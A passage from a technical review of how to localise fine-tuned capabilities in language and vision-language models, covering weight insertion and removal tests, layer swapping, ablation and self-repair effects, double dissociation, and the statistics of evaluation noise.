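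A successful graft also doesn't show that its weights are the only place where the skill could be found. In RoBERTa-base, Panigrahi and colleagues found most of the selected weights in the value matrices, the first MLP matrix and the normalisation weights, usually in the middle layers. In *Localize-and-Stitch*, He and colleagues report that their masks for the same model fall predominantly in the normalisation weights. This disagreement is probably due partly to how the weights were counted. RoBERTa-base has only about 38,000 normalisation weights, while a 1 per cent mask contains over 800,000 weights, so normalisation weights can't make up most of the mask. The percentages in *Localize-and-Stitch* presumably show what share of each component the mask selected.

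A removal test could restore the old values of only the 8,500 masked weights in the fine-tuned model and measure the drop in performance. A large drop would mean that the fine-tuned model depends on those weights. A small drop would mean that other weights can do the same job, as in the first column of the two-layer example, and that the search found one of several sufficient sets. Retraining the masked weights doesn't settle this, because it shows only that the skill can be learned there.

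### Inserting one head or neuron at a time

Sun and colleagues run insertion tests without learning a mask. They copy the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron from an instruction-tuned Llama model into its base model. A neuron here is one coordinate of the MLP's expanded vector, together with its columns in the gate and up matrices and its row in the down matrix. The 3-billion-parameter model has 672 heads and about 229,000 neurons.

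A single neuron rarely changes an answer enough to affect a test score, so they measure its effect inside the network, using a metric they build in three steps.

1. They run the tuned model on prompts with an instruction, such as to write only in capital letters, and on the same prompts without it. Subtracting the residual streams at a fixed position and averaging gives a direction *v* for each layer.
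2. They add this direction to the base model's stream at different layers and choose the layer where it best restores the behaviour. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this is layer 17 of 28.
3. They define *F* as the similarity between a model's stream at that layer and *v*.

The score for component *c* is the share of the gap in *F* that its new weights close, averaged over the inputs *x*:

$$E(c) = \mathop{\mathrm{mean}}_x\left[\frac{F(\theta^{\mathrm{ref}\leftarrow c},x) - F(\theta^{\mathrm{ref}},x)}{F(\theta^{\mathrm{ft}},x) - F(\theta^{\mathrm{ref}},x)}\right]$$

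This is the insertion counterpart of the normalised drop, with an internal measurement in place of a test score.

Testing every neuron this way takes days, so they also use a first-order approximation. To predict the effect of inserting a component, they multiply the gradient (slope) of *F* for each of its weights by that weight's actual change, and add up the products:

$$F(\theta^{\mathrm{ref}\leftarrow c},x) - F(\theta^{\mathrm{ref}},x) \approx \sum_{p\in c}\Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial F(\theta^{\mathrm{ref}},x)}{\partial\theta_p}$$

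The gradients for all weights come from the same calculation, so every component gets a score at once. The table shows how many of the top 20 heads or top 1,000 neurons the exact and approximate methods had in common, and how long each method took.

| Model and unit | Components in common | Exact method | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, heads | 66% | 6.4 minutes | 4.0 seconds |
| 8B, heads | 68% | 18 minutes | 4.6 seconds |
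| 13B, heads | 66% | 52 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 3B, neurons | 80% | 25 hours | 5.9 seconds |
| 8B, neurons | 53% | 5.6 days | 5.2 seconds |
| 13B, neurons | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

Two random selections would share about 3 per cent of the heads and well under 1 per cent of the neurons, so the approximation is a useful filter. But it misses half of the top neurons in the largest model. This is a problem because most of Sun and colleagues' findings about neurons depend on the approximate ranking, as they ran the exact neuron test in only a limited number of cases.

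Like the insertion test, the approximation also misses interactions between layers. Suppose *a* and *b* run from 0 (old weights) to 1 (new weights) for the two layers in the earlier example. If both layers are needed, the score could be 40 + 40*ab*. Its slope at the starting point is zero for each layer, so the approximation predicts no gain from inserting both. If either layer suffices, the score could be 40 + 40(*a* + *b* − *ab*). Each slope is then 40, so adding them predicts a joint gain of 80, twice the actual gain of 40.

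### Weight insertion and activation patching

Sun and colleagues compare their weight insertion method with a form of activation patching that copies a component's output, instead of its weights, from the tuned model into the base model on the same input. On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight insertion mostly picked out neurons in the early layers, with little overlap between the two sets of components.

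They then ran removal and insertion tests on the top-ranked groups. Disabling a few of the heads found by activation patching badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model brought back little of it, so these heads were necessary but not sufficient. The early neurons found by weight insertion came closer to being both, because disabling them did more damage and restoring them recovered much more. This suggests that early neurons write the signal for an instruction into the stream, and that middle-layer heads gather it and pass it on. Copying a head's output into the base model would then supply the gathered signal, but copying its weights would not, because the base model's early layers never produce the signal for the head to gather.

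They support this by tracing which neurons feed the important heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, an average of 35 per cent of the traced neurons were also on the list from weight insertion. This is weaker support than it seems, because both methods score neurons by multiplying a weight change by a gradient, so some overlap would be likely anyway. The tracing score is calculated for the input to one head instead of for *F* directly.

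The choice of measure also limits the results. The new weights of a component above layer 17 can't alter the stream at layer 17, so they score zero however much they affect the answer. The method can rank components below that layer, but it can't compare early layers with late ones. For later components, Sun and colleagues use a different measure, based on how closely the next-token predictions match those of the tuned model. The method also needs a direction that reliably restores the behaviour, and they found one for only six of the instructions in the IFEval benchmark.

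A component could also move the stream towards *v* without making the model follow the instruction, so they checked the model's behaviour by inserting the top 5 per cent of heads and neurons together. This restored a substantial part of the tuned model's performance, and components selected by weight insertion did better than those selected by activation patching. This is good evidence that the selected set is useful, but a joint test can't confirm the score of any single component.

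### Swapping thirds of a vision-language model

If a model is divided into only a few large parts, a researcher can test every combination. Li and colleagues did this to find out where reinforcement learning improves vision-language models. They used three published training recipes, OpenMMReasoner, MMR1 and ReVisual-R1. In each, developers fine-tuned a Qwen model on worked examples (supervised training), then trained it further by rewarding correct answers (reinforcement learning).

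They divided the language model's 28 layers into an early part (layers 0–9), a middle part (10–18) and a late part (19–27). For each recipe, they built all eight combinations of supervised and reinforcement-learned parts and measured three abilities:

- **Vision:** the model answers a question correctly with the image but not with a black image in its place.
- **Linking vision to reasoning:** the model answers a mathematical question correctly both with the image and with a written description of it.
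- **Reasoning:** the model solves a mathematics problem given as text.

In the table of scores, E, M and L show which parts (early, middle and late) come from the reinforcement-learned model. "None" is the supervised model and "All" is the reinforcement-learned one.

| Recipe and ability | None | E | M | L | E+M | E+L | M+L | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner, vision | 47 | 45 | 44 | 48 | 45 | 40 | 42 | 42 |
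| OpenMMReasoner, linking | 55 | 57 | 58 | 58 | 63 | 55 | 59 | 61 |
| OpenMMReasoner, reasoning | 78 | 73 | 80 | 73 | 78 | 73 | 81 | 78 |
| MMR1, vision | 44 | 45 | 41 | 41 | 45 | 43 | 37 | 50 |
| MMR1, linking | 46 | 56 | 52 | 50 | 50 | 57 | 51 | 54 |
| MMR1, reasoning | 60 | 79 | 56 | 64 | 64 | 72 | 61 | 62 |
| ReVisual-R1, vision | 40 | 37 | 40 | 42 | 41 | 46 | 42 | 35 |
| ReVisual-R1, linking | 56 | 56 | 60 | 58 | 58 | 51 | 59 | 59 |
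| ReVisual-R1, reasoning | 81 | 85 | 86 | 84 | 84 | 88 | 85 | 88 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the useful changes are in the middle and late layers. Their main evidence is that inserting both of these parts improved linking and reasoning in all three recipes, by between one and five points. But inserting the early and middle parts worked almost as consistently, with gains in five of the six comparisons and a tie in the other. The average gain was also slightly larger, at 3.5 points compared with 3.3 for the middle and late parts. Both combinations include the middle part, so these results give little reason to single out the late layers.

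The same table makes it possible to calculate all three measures from the start of this section. These are the results for reasoning, in points:

| Recipe and part | Insertion gain | Removal drop | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner, early | −5 | −3 | −3.0 |
| OpenMMReasoner, middle | 2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| OpenMMReasoner, late | −5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| MMR1, early | 19 | 1 | 9.3 |
| MMR1, middle | −4 | −10 | −7.7 |
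| MMR1, late | 4 | −2 | 0.3 |
| ReVisual-R1, early | 4 | 3 | 2.7 |
| ReVisual-R1, middle | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |
| ReVisual-R1, late | 3 | 4 | 2.7 |

The early part of MMR1 is the clearest exception to the claim. Inserting only its new weights from reinforcement learning raised the reasoning score by 19 points, while inserting the new weights in all three parts raised it by only 2. Removing the new early weights from the fully trained model lowered the score by 1 point. The early layers would therefore rank far above the others in an insertion test but seem to hardly matter in a removal test. Their Shapley value of 9.3 is far from both results. The new middle weights seem to cancel most of the benefit, since adding them to the new early part lowers the score from 79 to 64.

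In OpenMMReasoner, reinforcement learning didn't change the reasoning score, so there was no overall gain to locate, though changes in different parts may have offset one another. All the scores are whole numbers, so each test probably had about 100 questions, and differences of a few points could be chance. The 19-point difference is harder to attribute to chance, but it is also the largest of many comparisons.

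There is better evidence that the middle layers link vision to reasoning. Their Shapley values are the highest of the three parts in OpenMMReasoner (4.2) and ReVisual-R1 (4.5). In MMR1, however, they score only 0.2, and the early layers score highest at 5.2. The late layers score 0.2, 2.7 and 0.0 in the three models, respectively.

### Freezing parts during training

Li and colleagues also trained the OpenMMReasoner model with reinforcement learning, freezing one part at a time. They call this a test of necessity, but it differs from removal because the other layers can learn to compensate for the frozen part, as in pruning with retraining.

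| Model | Vision | Linking | Reasoning | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 | 46.5 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| Nothing frozen | 33 | 29 | 34 | 48.1 | 14.1 | 37.8 |
| Early part frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 | 48.2 | 21.0 | 34.5 |
| Middle part frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 | 46.5 | 15.5 | 35.7 |
| Late part frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 | 47.9 | 16.8 | 35.0 |

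Most of the improvements from reinforcement learning remained when the late part was frozen, although they write that freezing it eliminates the improvements on both their own three measures and the standard benchmarks. Reasoning rose from 26 to 34 whether or not the late part was frozen. With it frozen, linking rose by 6 points instead of 8, and the MathVista score by 1.4 instead of 1.6. On MathVision, the model with frozen late layers scored higher than the unfrozen one. Only the MathVerse result fits their claim, and there freezing the early part did slightly more harm.

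Reasoning also improved when the middle part was frozen, and the score of 38 was the highest. No single part had to change for reasoning to improve, which matches the two-layer example in which either layer suffices. The results do support the narrower claim that the early layers don't need to change, since freezing them gave the best scores on four of the six measures.

Even in this comparison, some of the differences could be due to training settings rather than freezing. The unfrozen model appears to be the published one, whereas the frozen models came from shorter runs with small batches and a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. The supervised OpenMMReasoner model scores 26 on reasoning in this experiment but 78 in the swapping experiment. Li and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

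## When does a drop in performance show that a layer holds the capability?

A drop under masking proves that changing the masked layer's weights, with all other weights fixed, lowered the score. Concluding that the layer holds the capability requires five further assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail | A control |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement removes only what it is meant to remove | The new weights also disrupt later layers | Repeat the test with a less disruptive replacement |
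| Other layers do not compensate | Later layers make up part of the loss | Mask the layer together with possible backups |
| The layer does the work itself | It passes on what earlier layers worked out | Separate the effect of its weights from the effect of its input |
| The weight change contains only the capability | Fine-tuning also changed format, length or style | Use a reference model that shares the new format |
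| The harm is specific to the task | Many tasks need the layer | Test other tasks and other layers |

### Harm from the replacement itself

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's output can lower performance. In "deletion", later modules lose information about the input that they would have used. In "spoofing", later modules receive wrong information, so they treat the input as a different one or get a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the drop caused by deletion shows what the component contributed. The same distinction applies to replacing weights.

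Restoring a layer's old weights can cause spoofing because fine-tuning changes many layers together. Suppose layer 9 writes a fact into the residual stream along one direction before fine-tuning and along a direction 60° away afterwards, and layer 12 has learned to read the new direction. Restoring layer 9's old weights halves the signal that layer 12 picks up, since cos 60° = 0.5. The score may fall even though layer 9 still writes the same fact, because it now writes it along the old direction.

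Neighbouring layers depend closely on each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites). When they doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. A fine-tuned layer may therefore make the wrong correction when the layer below it is restored to its old weights, although these experiments used intact models, not hybrids.

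The learned scales, or gains, in the normalisation step can also cause a mismatch, because a module's effective weight is its own weight times the gain on its input. Suppose the reference model has a weight of 0.4 and a gain of 1.0, and the fine-tuned model has 0.3 and 1.5. Their effective weights are 0.40 and 0.45. Restoring the reference weight but keeping the fine-tuned gain gives 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60, which is higher than in either model. Restoring the gains that feed a module along with its matrices avoids this mismatch, but it did not fix Shao and Wu's failed swap at 7 billion parameters.

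Hybrids work as often as they do because the two models usually share a trained starting point. Neyshabur and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network are linearly mode-connected, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. A shared starting point helps partly because the order of neurons in an MLP is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, so two networks trained separately can do the same calculation with their neurons in different orders. A matrix from one would then connect the wrong neurons in the other. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to disturb the order it starts with.

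After heavy fine-tuning, layers with the same number may not match in function, even if both models started from the same weights. *Beyond Layer-Wise Merging* argues that such layers can differ considerably in function between a vision-language model and a language model. Its merging method pairs layers by similarity instead of position, and it improved a Qwen vision model's results on mathematical reasoning by an average of 4.4 per cent. This is indirect evidence of a mismatch, because the method also adjusts how much of each model goes into each layer.

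A sham replacement would help measure how fragile a layer is to weight changes in general. The researcher adds a random change to the layer's fine-tuned weights, equal in size to the change that masking makes. If the random change lowers performance as much as masking does, the drop under masking is weak evidence of what fine-tuning put in that layer.

### Less disruptive replacements

Li and Janson's own remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

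$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathop{\mathrm{mean}}_x\; L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the intact model's prediction for input *x*, *M* with index *a* is the model with the component's output fixed at *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two predictions are. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant, because even a random replacement is a mixture of constants. Any extra loss under zeros or random values must therefore come from spoofing.

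Other replacement methods can cause much more loss than optimal ablation. Li and Janson tested every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the loss when they replaced the component's output with zeros, 33.0 per cent of the loss when they used its average output, and 17.7 per cent of the loss when they used its output on another, randomly chosen sentence.

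The method also works on weights, because setting a module's weights to zero and its output bias to *a*\* makes the module output the same vector for every token. This replacement is destructive, so it can be used to check a map made with zeros or with the 1/N constant, but not one made with reference weights.

Optimal ablation can also miss a module's contribution. Like the average output, the best constant can preserve a signal that the module sends on every question, such as one that makes the model write out its steps. If performance drops a lot under zeros but only a little under optimal ablation, the module may be supplying something constant that the task needs, or zeroing it may do harm for unrelated reasons.

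Fitting the constants also takes more compute. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts each constant at the average output and trains it for up to 1,000 steps. For the 64 attention and MLP modules of a 32-layer model, fitting could take 64,000 steps, while ordinary masking needs 64 evaluations. A precaution that takes less compute is to repeat the experiment with average outputs, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does after noting that zero is an arbitrary value for a component.

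Some later work looks for harmful replacements instead of mild ones. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits weight matrices into smaller components, and counts a component as unimportant for an input only if the output stays the same however much of the component is removed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds masks optimised to do as much damage as possible. Testing with these masks is stricter than removing all the supposedly unimportant components at once, because components with opposite effects could cancel out if removed together. The two approaches are complementary because a layer is probably needed if performance drops under even the mildest replacement, and probably not needed if performance holds under the harshest.

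### Compensation by later layers

Even a clean replacement can give a misleadingly small drop if the rest of the network makes up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. They usually measure it with logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token. A module's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later module. If nothing else changed, removing the module would lower the logit by that amount.

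In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. The leading token's logit often fell by much less than the layer's direct contribution, because later attention layers contributed more and late MLPs that normally lower the logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training, so it can't have learned to compensate that way.

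Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. The repair was rarely complete, and it varied so much between tokens that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so normalisation amplifies what is left. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the shorter stream causes normalisation to scale up the remaining logit by 2 per cent. The logit becomes 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough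 guide.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the total effect on the answer. They varied the signal from these neurons by a factor λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured the contribution *E* of each later unit *r*:

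$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units, and 68 responded to the signal along such a line. For 52 of them the slope γ was negative, meaning the unit opposed the signal in proportion to its strength. They conclude that these units oppose the signal all the time, and that removing the signal merely stops them from doing so. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they examined. This doesn't directly contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent, because the two teams measured different components on different text and divided by different totals.

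How to interpret a drop depends on how later units compensate for the missing layer. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to a logit and a later unit acts as a counterweight, responding to the layer by subtracting 0.7. Removing the layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3, which is the layer's net contribution in the intact model. If the later unit is instead a backup that adds 0.7 only when the layer is removed, the logit still falls by 0.3, but the layer was contributing the full 1.0. Masking therefore understates the layer's normal contribution only in the backup case.

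Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe what looks like a true backup. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads for indirect object identification changed the margin between the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. But a head that seems dormant can still fit Ahmad and colleagues' line. If own is 1 and γ is −1, the head contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 once the signal is gone, without anything switching it on.

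Gong and colleagues' method works as a control in either case. They measure how much each component matters in the intact model, measure it again with the main heads removed, and rank components by the increase. The corresponding quantity for masking layer *u* when layer *l* may be hiding its importance is

$$G_{u|l} = \big[S(\theta^{(l)}) - S(\theta^{(l,u)})\big] - \big[S(\theta^{\mathrm{ft}}) - S(\theta^{(u)})\big]$$

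where the superscripts here list the masked layers. A large positive value means that layer *u* matters more once layer *l* is masked. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the ranking responds to which heads are missing and not just to how much harm their removal does.

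The experiment in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to masking because it changed weights. It rounded the weights of ten attention heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution to the margin between the names fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin itself fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up for about two-thirds of the drop.

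Self-repair also weakened with size across six Pythia models trained on the same data. When removing heads had taken away 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored slightly more than the full amount, while the largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12 logits. The same internal loss would look harmless in the small model but serious in the large one, so drops from models of different sizes are hard to compare. None of these studies restored reference weights, and it is unknown how much a model compensates when the old weights still perform part of the task.

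### Doing the work or passing it on

A layer can be necessary for a calculation without performing it. For example, an attention module might copy a number from the question to the position where a later MLP adds it to another number. Zeroing the attention module would ruin the model's arithmetic, even though the MLP does the addition.

Reference replacement partly avoids this problem. Let *F* be what a module computes and *x* the stream that enters it. The difference between the module's output in the fine-tuned and reference models has two parts:

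$$F_{\mathrm{ft}}(x_{\mathrm{ft}}) - F_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \big[F_{\mathrm{ft}}(x_{\mathrm{ft}}) - F_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{\mathrm{ft}})\big] + \big[F_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{\mathrm{ft}}) - F_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

The first bracket is the change caused by the module's own new weights, and the second is the change from earlier layers that the old module would have passed on anyway. Restoring the old weights removes the first bracket and leaves the second, whereas zeroing the module removes its whole output. If a module only relays new information through its old connections, restoring its old weights should cause little or no drop in performance. Computing both brackets on the same inputs shows how much of the change in a module's output comes from earlier layers.

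But fine-tuning can also change a module so that it relays new information. For example, it might change the query weights so that attention moves information from the image that it didn't move before. Reference replacement would then cause a drop because of weights in the masked module, but those weights would control where information goes, not what the model does with it. Sun and colleagues therefore call the components they find "candidate" carriers of a capability, and use activation patching to trace where the signal goes next.

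Some networks may not cleanly separate the weights that transform data from those that move it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained small networks to add or multiply two numbers depending on an instruction. They then froze the weights and searched for the subset needed for each operation, setting the rest to zero. When they kept only the weights for addition and asked for a product, a feedforward network tended to give the sum, while a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers. The multiplication score alone would not distinguish these failures, so it helps to read the wrong answers as well as count them. Csordás and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks have no tendency to separate moving data from transforming it, because the same weights have to do both.

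There may also be no single layer that holds the capability, because one mechanism can span several layers, as Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. A model might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over many layers, and masking any one of those layers could then lower the score. They propose splitting the weights into components that can cross layers, and their method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, including some that spanned layers. When a mechanism spans layers, the drops in score show which layers hold parts of it, but no single layer holds all of it.

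### Other things that fine-tuning changed

Besides mathematics, a model fine-tuned on worked solutions may learn to write longer answers, put the result in a fixed format and stop at a particular point. Restoring a layer's original weights can undo any of these habits. Sun and colleagues don't assume that their paired models differ only in the ability they study, and they measure a specific internal signal instead of relying on a test score alone.

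For an ordinary test, it helps to split accuracy into the share of answers the grader can read and the accuracy among those. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives readable answers to 98 per cent of questions and gets 61 per cent of those right, scoring 59.8. After masking, it gives readable answers to 70 per cent and gets 60 per cent of those right, scoring 42.0. If only readability had changed, the score would have been 0.70 × 61 = 42.7. Format therefore accounts for 17.1 of the 17.8 points lost, unless the questions with readable answers are also the easier ones.

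A more thorough control would use a different reference model. Researchers could fine-tune a second copy of the original model on answers with the same layout and length but only trivial reasoning, and use its weights as the replacement. Both models would then have learned most of the format, so a drop in performance would more likely come from losing the reasoning. However, fine-tuning would have changed the two copies in different ways, which could make their layers less compatible.

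### Double dissociation

If masking a layer lowers performance on mathematics but not on trivia, the layer might be specialised for mathematics, or mathematics might be easier to disrupt. Scientists who study brain injuries try to resolve the same ambiguity by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to area A harms task 1 but not task 2, and damage to area B harms task 2 but not task 1.

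This pattern rules out the explanation that both tasks depend on one shared resource and differ only in how much they need. If damage to A left less of the resource than damage to B, performance on both tasks should be at least as bad after damage to A, so neither task could be worse after damage to B. The two areas must therefore affect the tasks in at least two separate ways.

Chen and colleagues' evidence that early layers are important for general questions and later ones for mathematics comes from two experiments, one on LLaVA and the other on the merged model. Together the results look like a double dissociation, but neither experiment showed the full pattern. A proper test would use the same model and the same reference in both experiments.

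Even a perfect double dissociation doesn't show that two tasks need different kinds of processing. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, found the weights needed for each pair, and then removed them. The table shows average accuracy in per cent; the intact networks scored 100 on both pairs.

| Network and weights removed | Accuracy on first pair | Accuracy on second pair |
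|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, first pair's weights | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward, second pair's weights | 92 | 21 |
| Recurrent, first pair's weights | 2 | 100 |
| Recurrent, second pair's weights | 99 | 2 |

Both tasks are addition, but the networks had learned it twice because the two pairs used separate inputs and outputs. In a vision-language model, questions with and without images could likewise depend on different weights that do much the same thing.

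Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, show that the method can mislead even in a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, and removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn to see whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others.

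If only Donkey Kong needs one transistor and only Space Invaders needs another, the result is a double dissociation, and one could call the first a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds binary digits, and a given game may or may not depend on it. They suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if the processor did the same operation at every step. For language models, this favours narrow tests, such as the short sums that Shrestha and colleagues used, over broad benchmarks that combine reading, planning and arithmetic.

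The comparison has limits because a layer makes up far more of a network than a transistor does of a processor. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a large unit, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. They don't count this as understanding how the system works, but layer-wise masking is only meant to find a capability's rough location.

### What masking does well

Even with these problems, masking is no worse than observing a network, because it intervenes on the network directly. It also takes little enough compute that researchers can run it on every layer, then use more demanding controls on the few that stand out.

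Comparisons between layers can also be accurate when the individual drops are not. If compensation hid half of every layer's contribution, the ranking would stay the same. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large error seldom changes which ones rank highest, though it can change how borderline components are classified. Li and Janson's results partly support this. They used as their standard a replacement taken from the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant information and disturbs little else. Rankings based on this standard correlated at 0.83 with those based on average outputs and 0.91 with those based on optimal ablation, but only 0.59 with those based on zeros.

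This defence works only if the bias is similar across layers, and it often isn't. Late layers have few layers after them to compensate, while McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation in the middle of the network. Suppose a middle layer contributes 10 points and later layers restore 70 per cent of the loss, while a late layer contributes 6 points and later layers restore 20 per cent. The measured drops are 3.0 and 4.8 points, so the less important layer ranks first. Comparing the same type of module in neighbouring layers is safer. Uneven compensation could therefore more easily explain Chen and colleagues' contrast between early and later layers than the way layer 23 stands out from its neighbours in Nepal and colleagues' Qwen models.

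## How much of the result depends on the test and the sample?

Even with good controls on the replacement, a layer can seem important because the test was small, the researcher examined many layers, or the scoring method magnifies some kinds of damage.

### Sampling error

In the AIME swap experiment, the base model solved 2 of 30 problems and the hybrid with new output projections solved 6. If the two models were equally good and the runs were independent, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.25 by Fisher's exact test.

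Both models attempted the same problems, so a paired test is more suitable, but the result can't reach statistical significance with that test either. In the most favourable case, the hybrid solved the base model's two problems and four others. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance that all four would go the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, well above the usual limit of 0.05.

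A model's score can also vary between runs of the same test, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, including the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from the swap experiment. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. Scores varied most on small tests such as AIME 2024, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. Moving one model between computing clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Larger models' scores also vary between runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2025 ranged from 30 to 70 per cent.

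For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model answers 60 per cent of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 50 to 70 per cent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error next to every score.

The formula is unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it gives a margin of error of zero when a model gets every question wrong, as two of the AIME hybrids did. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0 to 11 per cent for a score of 0 out of 30. That range includes the base model's 6.7 per cent, so the two zeros don't show that those swaps lowered the score.

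Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, a model that fails one version of a MathVerse problem will often fail the others. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

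### Comparing answers to the same questions

Masking is well suited to paired comparison, because the masked and unmasked models share nearly all their weights and tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose the unmasked model gets 60 of 100 questions right and the masked model gets 50. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the unmasked model gets right, and *c* the number that only the masked model gets right. The standard error of the drop is approximately

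$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If *b* is 14 and *c* is 4, this gives a standard error of 4.1 points, and the drop is 10 ± 8. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 7.0 points and a drop of 10 ± 14, which could easily be chance. Both calculations use the same data, but only the paired one takes into account that 82 answers stayed right or stayed wrong.

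Averaging several answers to each question reduces the error further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from a model's varying answers to a question from the noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the noise from varying answers. In paired comparisons this noise is usually the larger, and on MATH-500 it is typically more than twice the noise from the choice of questions. If the two standard errors are 2 points and 1 point, the combined error is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 points, and averaging 16 answers to each question reduces it to √(2²/16 + 1²) ≈ 1.1 points.

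The next table shows Wang's estimates of the smallest detectable difference between two models on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, when the better model's accuracy is around 50 per cent.

| Method | Smallest detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 |

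Miller advises against setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to zero unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At zero temperature, the model answers each question either always correctly or always incorrectly, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The score no longer changes between runs, but it depends more on which questions are in the test.

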